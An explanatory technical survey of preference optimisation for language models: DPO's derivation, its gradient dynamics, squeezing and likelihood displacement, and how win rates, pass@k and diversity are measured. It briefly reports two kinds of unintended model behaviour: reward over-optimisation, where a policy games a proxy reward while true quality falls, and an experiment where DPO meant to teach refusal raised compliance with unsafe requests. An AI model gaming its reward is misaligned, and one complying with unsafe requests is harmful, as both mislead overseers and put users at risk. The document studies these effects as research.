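# Negative-sample terms in preference optimisation: does pushing a language model away from bad responses help?

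## How models are trained on preferences, and how the results are measured

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, and then to imitate a smaller collection of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled to show which response is better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from these pairs, uses a loss that rewards only the gap in probability between the better response and the worse one. Some researchers add a negative-sample term to that loss, solely to lower the probability of a response judged unwanted. It is not obvious that this should help, because DPO already lowers the probability of the worse response relative to the better one.

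### Response probabilities and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

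Here $\pi$ is the policy, the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.4. A more realistic response of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has a log-probability of about −45, or a probability near $4\times10^{-20}$. Log-probability therefore tends to fall as responses get longer, which is why some losses divide it by length. Because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, any probability that a training step removes from one response must go to others.

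A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). The preference may come from a person or from another language model. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that appears often in this literature, uses GPT-4 as the judge. It contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers can then rank the responses by score to form pairs. Such pairs are off-policy for a model later trained on them, because other models wrote the responses. On-policy data are responses that the current model has just generated.

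To turn verdicts into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

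### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. This makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model only approximates human taste. One that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the response that people had preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

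The policy then trains against the reward model, usually with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. Its objective has a reward part and a penalty part:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. *KL* stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

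$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples. As cameronrwolfe explains in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the usual method is to generate a response with the current policy, add up its token log-probabilities under each model, and subtract one total from the other. Training penalises this divergence because the reward model is fallible. OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), were trained with a KL penalty on every token for this reason.

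The divergence is not symmetric, and its direction matters for negative-sample terms. It heavily penalises a policy for moving towards text that the reference model would hardly ever write, but only weakly penalises it for dropping individual responses. Suppose a policy drops one response completely and spreads the freed probability over all the others in proportion to what they had. If the reference model gave the dropped response probability $q$, the KL is $-\log(1-q)$. That is 0.11 for $q=0.1$, and practically zero for a response as improbable as the 200-token one above.

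### From RLHF to DPO

DPO reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and the derivation is short. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

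To see why, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\|\pi^*]$. The policy has no influence on $\log Z(x)$, so the best it can do is to bring the KL to zero by equalling $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopeless to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

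$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ (with parameters $\theta$) in place of $\pi^*$, insert the difference into the reward model's loss, group the terms by model, and the DPO loss follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)},\quad m_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

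Both $m$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are differences of log-probabilities that two forward passes can compute. The policy's own difference, $m$, is the plain margin, and $m-m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the margin relative to the reference model.

The cancellation that reduces the computation DPO needs also leaves undetermined whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. Suppose that one training run raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 2, while another lowers them by 3 and 7 respectively. In both runs the margin relative to the reference model is 4, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss on the pair is 0.51. Yet in the second run the model has become much less likely to write the answer that the annotator preferred. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites many papers that report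 both probabilities falling under DPO.

### What a separate term could target

DPO scores the difference between two stored responses, and its loss includes no others. Whether a separate term against bad responses would add anything may well depend on which bad responses it uses, and the proposals differ more on this than you would expect from their similar names.

A negative-sample term can push the model away from the rejected response already stored in the dataset. This needs no new data, but DPO already acts on the same text, so the term is justified only if DPO pushes against the rejected response by the wrong amount or ties that push too closely to what happens to the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues included a related method, "unlikelihood", among their baselines, which penalises the rejected response directly.

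A negative-sample term can instead penalise a response that the model itself generates. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Sun (2026) takes the reference model's greedy response (the text produced by picking the most probable token at every step) and penalises it as a third response beside the stored pair. Sun argues that stored pairs are often off-policy, while the greedy response shows what the model is inclined to write. The penalty therefore applies to text that has substantial probability under the model. However, no annotator has judged the greedy response, and it may be good. Sun leaves open how to tell the harmful cases from the acceptable ones.

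The target can also be a set of bad examples that aren't paired with better ones. Machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular material, uses this kind of data, and Sun borrows two penalties from that field, NPO and SimNPO. With unpaired examples, the loss doesn't specify where the probability removed from the bad examples should go.

### Accuracy

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so researchers report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed baseline's. The judge is usually another language model. AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark behind many of the figures on DPO variants, has 805 instructions. Its baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. For each instruction, a judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the evaluated model's response is better than the baseline's. The win rate is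 the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

A training method that only makes responses longer can look like a large improvement. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary responses with those it gave when only its instructions were changed. The model won 22.9% of these comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

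Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would have been at equal lengths. The baseline's length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. The correction also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

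Length control can reverse the ranking of DPO and its relatives. Among Sun's baselines on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, plain DPO had a higher raw win rate than a variant called AlphaDPO (70.4% against 65.3%), but a lower one after length control (66.9% against 74.9%). DPO's responses were about 13% longer. Length can still affect the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the same model scored from 23% to 29% on it, depending on the length it was instructed to write. Gains of two or three points are therefore somewhat suspect when the average length has also changed.

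Mathematics is simpler to evaluate because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Common test sets are GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The basic score is the share of problems the model gets right in one attempt, called pass@1 when answers are sampled randomly.

### Diversity

A model can gain accuracy by concentrating its probability on fewer responses. The resulting loss of variety matters for some uses, such as sampling many attempts at a hard problem or generating twenty different story openings.

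Researchers measure the diversity of a model's outputs in several ways. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. It can be computed over the next token and averaged across positions, or computed over the final answers in a batch of samples. Cruder measures count the distinct answers, or the distinct short word sequences, in the batch. To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model to convert each response into a vector, then average the distances between vectors. The Vendi score converts the similarities between responses into an effective number of different outputs, which is 1 for sixteen identical responses and 16 for sixteen wholly dissimilar ones.

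Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the base version of the open model Olmo 3 with a post-trained one on creative-writing prompts. The count of distinct word sequences, normalised for length, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They also separated the variety lost because the model gave fewer wrong answers from the variety lost among correct answers. Loss among correct answers made up only 38% of the decline on one coding benchmark, but 83% on a test of instruction-following.

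For problems with checkable answers, many papers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@32 of 81%. In practice $p$ is unknown, and inserting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard estimator draws $n\ge k$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes the share of all $k$-sized subsets that contain at least one success:

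$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Training can raise a model's accuracy on one attempt while lowering its coverage over many. A model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 above 99%. If training makes it always right on one problem and always wrong on the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@16 drops to 50%. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this pattern pass@k inversion and traces it to problems that the original model rarely solved.

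Pass@k at large $k$ is not quite a measure of diversity, though it is often treated as one. For a given $k$, it depends only on the success rate $p$, so a model with one memorised solution and a model with fifty different ones get the same score if they succeed equally often. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct solutions. Pass@32 was 97% for both, but the share of distinct three-word sequences among the correct solutions was 15% lower after reinforcement learning.

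### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that further training improves the training objective, or a learned reward, while true quality falls. Observing it requires measuring true quality at many points along a training run, and human judgements at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then trained the policy against a proxy. At each stage they recorded the gold reward and the KL divergence from the initial policy.

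Gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy, among them its size. DPO has no separate proxy, but the same test carries over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) puts GPT-4 win rates in the place of gold reward, and the same formula fits, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

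How far a policy can safely move from its starting model depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model matched the formula closely. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further adds risk without further gain. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as much data extends the useful range by only about 2.3 units of KL.

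KL distance from the reference model is a poor scale for comparing different methods, however. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. With reinforcement learning, quality rose to its peak and then declined over much larger KL distances. A loss whose quality peaks at a larger KL is therefore not necessarily safer. The height of each method's peak and the quality lost by training past it are more informative.

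## What the pairwise loss already does to the rejected response

DPO pushes the probability of the rejected response down with the same weight as it pushes the chosen response up. A negative-sample term aimed at the rejected response adds to the downward push, so its likely effect depends on what that push already does. The existing push is often too strong, making the chosen response and many other responses less likely along with the rejected one.

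### The gradient of the DPO loss

Take a single preference pair, and write $\tilde m$ for its margin relative to the reference model. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\tilde m)$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so every step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Both pushes carry the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$, which starts at $\beta/2$, when the policy still equals the reference model, and shrinks as the margin grows. With a small $\beta$ it shrinks very slowly. At $\beta=0.01$, the value that Pipano and colleagues used, a pair with a margin of 100 still receives 54% of its initial push, although the odds of the chosen response against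 the rejected one have improved by a factor of about $10^{43}$. The factor depends only on the margin, not on how unlikely the rejected response has become.

Other pairwise losses have gradients of the same shape, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out. Let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ their gradients with respect to the model's parameters. For any loss that depends on the policy only through $z_w$ and $z_l$, the chain rule gives the direction of training as

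$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=d_w\,s_w-d_l\,s_l,\qquad d_w=-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_w},\quad d_l=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_l}$$

The vectors $s_w$ and $s_l$ come from the model and the data, so the designer of a loss controls only the two weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. In DPO the weights are equal, $d_w=d_l=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$. They are also equal in IPO, a variant with a fixed target margin, but there they fall to zero when the margin reaches the target. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response increases $d_w$, and adding a negative-sample term on the stored rejected response increases $d_l$.

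### Why similar responses drag each other down

The two pushes act on the same parameters, so each of them also moves the other response. In the limit of very small training steps, Chen and colleagues' equations for the two log-probabilities are

$$\frac{dz_w}{dt}=d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\,(s_w\cdot s_l),\qquad \frac{dz_l}{dt}=d_w\,(s_w\cdot s_l)-d_l\|s_l\|^2$$

where $t$ is training time. The inner product $s_w\cdot s_l$ is positive when a change of parameters that makes one response likelier also makes the other likelier. That is the usual situation, since two answers to the same prompt tend to have a language, a subject and many words in common. The push against the rejected response then pulls the chosen one down too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, named this coupling gradient entanglement.

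The lengths of the two gradients matter a lot, as a made-up example shows. Let $s_w$ have length 1 and $s_l$ length 1.5, with a cosine of 0.8, so their inner product is 1.2. With DPO's equal weights, both set to 1 for simplicity, the chosen log-probability changes at a rate of $1-1.2=-0.2$ and the rejected one at $1.2-2.25=-1.05$. The margin grows, and both responses become less likely. If a negative-sample term raises $d_l$ to 1.5, the margin grows faster, but the chosen log-probability falls at a rate of 0.8, four times as fast as before.

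Exchange the two lengths and the same addition is useful. With equal weights the chosen log-probability now rises at 1.05, but the rejected one rises as well, at 0.2. Yuan and colleagues warn about this outcome in safety training, where the main purpose may be to stop the model from producing the rejected text. Raising $d_l$ to 1.5 turns the rejected response's rise into a fall of 0.3 and leaves the chosen one rising at 0.45. So there are pairs on which DPO pushes too weakly against the rejected response, and a separate term could correct that. (Chen and colleagues call the range of $d_w/d_l$ that preserves the chosen response while suppressing the rejected one the disentanglement band.)

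The damaging case seems to be more common in practice. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, and DPO lowered both log-probabilities in their runs on a summarisation dataset. If the two gradients had equal lengths, DPO could not lower the chosen response's log-probability, because the inner product of two vectors of equal length never exceeds that length squared. A response's gradient tends to be longer when the response has more tokens or the model assigns those tokens lower probabilities, so the main concern is rejected responses that are long and improbable.

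Shared wording between the chosen and rejected responses makes the inner product larger. Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, which they trained to label the sentiment of short posts. In one dataset, the chosen and rejected responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". In others, identical words followed the label, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". DPO raised the chosen response's log-probability when the responses were single words, but lowered it when they shared a suffix, and lowered it further when the suffix was longer.

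Their analysis traces the damage to the words after the point where the two responses differ. At that point, DPO raises the probability of the chosen word and lowers that of the rejected one, as intended. The responses share the later words, and DPO pushes each of these up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, in contexts that are nearly the same to the model. The strength of each push is roughly one minus the word's current probability. If the model gives a later word a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one, the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so the net push is downward.

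### A lower loss with a less likely chosen response

Entanglement concerns individual training steps, but the loss also allows training to end at a bad policy. For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and let $\beta=1$.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1, and that $\beta=1$. A policy that moves these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.05 raises the first by a factor of 1.5 and halves the second. The odds between them improve threefold, and the DPO loss is $-\log(3/4)=0.288$. Another policy moves them to 0.2 and 0.01, which halves the first and cuts the second tenfold. The odds improve fivefold, and the loss is $-\log(5/6)=0.182$. The second policy therefore has the lower loss, even though it makes the chosen response half as likely as it was under the reference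 model.

Under that policy, all the other responses have a total probability of 0.79, up from 0.5 under the reference model. The loss would be the same whether the extra 0.29 went to good paraphrases of the chosen response or to gibberish.

This is surprising because DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, which should discourage the policy from moving probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Pipano and colleagues found that the same loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Each of those responses contributes $\pi_\theta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the penalty. This term is zero when the policy matches the reference model and negative when the policy's probability is lower, reaching its minimum at $1/e$ (about 37%) of the reference probability. In the full KL divergence, positive terms from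 responses that gain probability more than offset the negative ones, but nothing offsets them when the penalty covers only the stored pair. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some response outside the pair has a reward at least as high, every optimum of this truncated objective gives both stored responses at most $1/e$ of their reference probabilities.

The proof does not show which of the two objectives a real training run resembles. In the paper's experiments, which trained Llama 3 8B on a summarisation dataset, training looked like the truncated one. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes.

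There is also an argument that the chosen response has to fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts it. For responses drawn from the reference model itself, the average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta]\le 0$$

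Any change to the policy away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model. Developers commonly fine-tune on the chosen responses before they run DPO, so the chosen responses resemble those samples. But the account goes too far in describing a fall in their log-probability as inevitable, because the chosen responses are supposed to be the better ones in their pairs, and a policy can make them more likely while making other responses less likely. The argument shows that some decline in the chosen log-probability is weak evidence of harm, and it matters more which responses become more likely.

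### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced part of the missing probability to the softmax, the function at the end of a language model that turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. A gradient step of size 1 against token $y$ changes the logits as follows:

$$z_i\;\leftarrow\;z_i+p_i\ \ (i\neq y),\qquad z_y\;\leftarrow\;z_y+p_y-1$$

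Every token other than the target gets a boost equal to its own probability, so the likeliest tokens get the largest boosts. With only three tokens, at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one such step gives these results:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After a step against C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| After a step against A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The step against C, the unlikely token, lowers its probability by 0.07. If A and B had gained that amount in proportion to their existing probabilities, B would have risen to 0.32. Instead, B falls by 0.04 and A gains everything that B and C lose, which is called the squeezing effect. The step against A, the most likely token, has a much milder effect. A falls by 0.16, most of which goes to B, and C gains a little.

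Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a softmax classifier with fixed input features, pushing down one option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. More of the remaining options lose probability when the distribution is more peaked and when the option being pushed down is less likely. In a simulation with 50 options, they pushed down one that already had a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely option rose sharply and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely.

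They then looked for the same pattern in language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and of many texts absent from the training data, such as paraphrases, answers to unrelated questions and strings of random words. All of these log-probabilities fell under DPO. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen during ordinary fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

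The measurement shows that the model's next-token distributions became much sharper, but not that any one complete response became more likely, because the most likely token can change from one check to the next and each prediction follows the chosen text instead of the model's own. The sharpening still accounts for the missing probability, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that it explains why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the same pattern on a model of 410 million parameters in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, which proposes weakening the push once a rejected response is already improbable. DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses by 11.9 log units and that of the rejected ones by 26.4, while the most likely tokens rose by 5.9. Unrelated responses fell by 27.6, more than the rejected ones. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*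 (2025) describes squeezing in models that also take images as input, and attributes it to rejected responses that the model can already distinguish easily from the chosen ones.

If improbable rejected responses cause the problem, making them more probable before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by fine-tuning a 1.8-billion-parameter model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then running DPO. Before DPO, the model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with one language model as judge and 60% with another, but the second judge gave it only 52% after two passes and 54% after six. Mouiche and Bahi used the same method on their smaller model with less success. Unrelated responses fell by 20.3 log units, less than under plain DPO, but the chosen responses fell by 12.2, slightly more than under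 plain DPO. Squeezing probably explains the fall of unrelated responses better than it explains the fall of chosen ones.

One reason to expect this is that the analysis covers only the negative push, while DPO always pairs it with a positive one. Where the two responses still have the same preceding text, the $p_i$ terms in the two logit updates cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and the others don't change. In the three-token example, with B chosen and C rejected, one DPO step of size 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. B gains probability, and A, previously the most likely token, loses it. After the responses diverge, the terms no longer cancel because the two pushes act in different contexts.

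A separate penalty on a third response has no positive partner in any context, so the squeezing analysis applies to it more directly than to DPO. The same is true of machine unlearning, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists with DPO as a use of negative gradients. The choice of target therefore matters. A penalty on text that the model would hardly ever write resembles the step against C and sharpens the distribution further. Sun's penalty falls on the reference model's greedy response, which consists of the most likely tokens, so it resembles the step against A, at least at the start of training. The probability then goes mainly to the next most likely option, which may or may not be a better answer.

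### Do the model's own responses make safer pairs?

Ren and Sutherland's account predicts less damage from on-policy pairs, because a model rarely assigns low probability to a response it has just written. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) reach the same prediction in *3D-Properties*. Their three D's are a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, a degradation of training into mere suppression of those responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and find that the gradient on the rejected one is $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ times as large as the gradient on the chosen one. If the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, this factor is 20, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches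 zero.

The push on the logits is still bounded, because a softmax scales down a logit's effect on an improbable token's probability by about as much as Yan and colleagues' factor scales it up. The equal weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ describe the same loss in terms of log-probabilities. Even so, their toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, behaves as they describe. The chosen responses gain probability at first and then lose it, while the probability moves to the two responses that never appear in the training pairs.

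They also trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, taking each response in a pair either from the model itself or from an outside source. The table shows the share of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13-billion model | 33-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
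| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| From outside | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | From outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| From outside | From outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the squeezing account well, since it got worse only in the two settings where the rejected responses came from outside. But pairs taken wholly from outside helped the larger model almost as much as its own, which the account doesn't explain. The outside rejected responses also came from a weaker model and probably contained different mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their source.

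### When training to refuse made models refuse less

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treat displacement and squeezing as the same thing. The distinction is useful because the chosen response can lose probability to something other than the model's most likely response.

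Razin and colleagues began with very simple preference data, consisting of a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and one-token answers. They briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on the one prompt. They did this for ten different prompts. The probabilities below are averages over the ten runs, before DPO and at the lowest point during it.

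| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

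When a model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability to other spellings of the same answer. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

The three-token softmax cannot produce this result because DPO always raises the chosen token there. In a real model, the logits cannot move independently. The model computes a vector called the hidden state from the text so far, and each token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state and that token's own fixed-length vector. When DPO trains on a pair, it moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

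As a simplified example, suppose that the vectors have a single coordinate, which measures agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state by $-1-(-2)=+1$, towards agreement. The logits of the three tokens then change by 2, −1 and −2. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both. Yuan and colleagues proved that DPO behaves well on single tokens, but their proof holds the hidden state fixed, so it does not rule this out.

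The same pattern appears with full-length responses in the safety experiment. Razin and colleagues took unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two responses to every request. A judge model marked which responses were refusals. Refusals counted as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. They then ran DPO on these pairs to teach the models to refuse, but refusal rates on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out requests were similar.

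Both models had already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of them the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it had with "Never" and "No", and some of that probability went to compliance. Each model had written its own pairs, so the rejected responses were not improbable. On-policy data may protect against squeezing, but two answers sampled from the same model are also likely to be similar, which makes entanglement worse.

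To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over all the positions of the chosen and the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the equation for the chosen log-probability with equal weights, but with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen log-probability will fall. Computing the score before training takes only one forward pass over the data.

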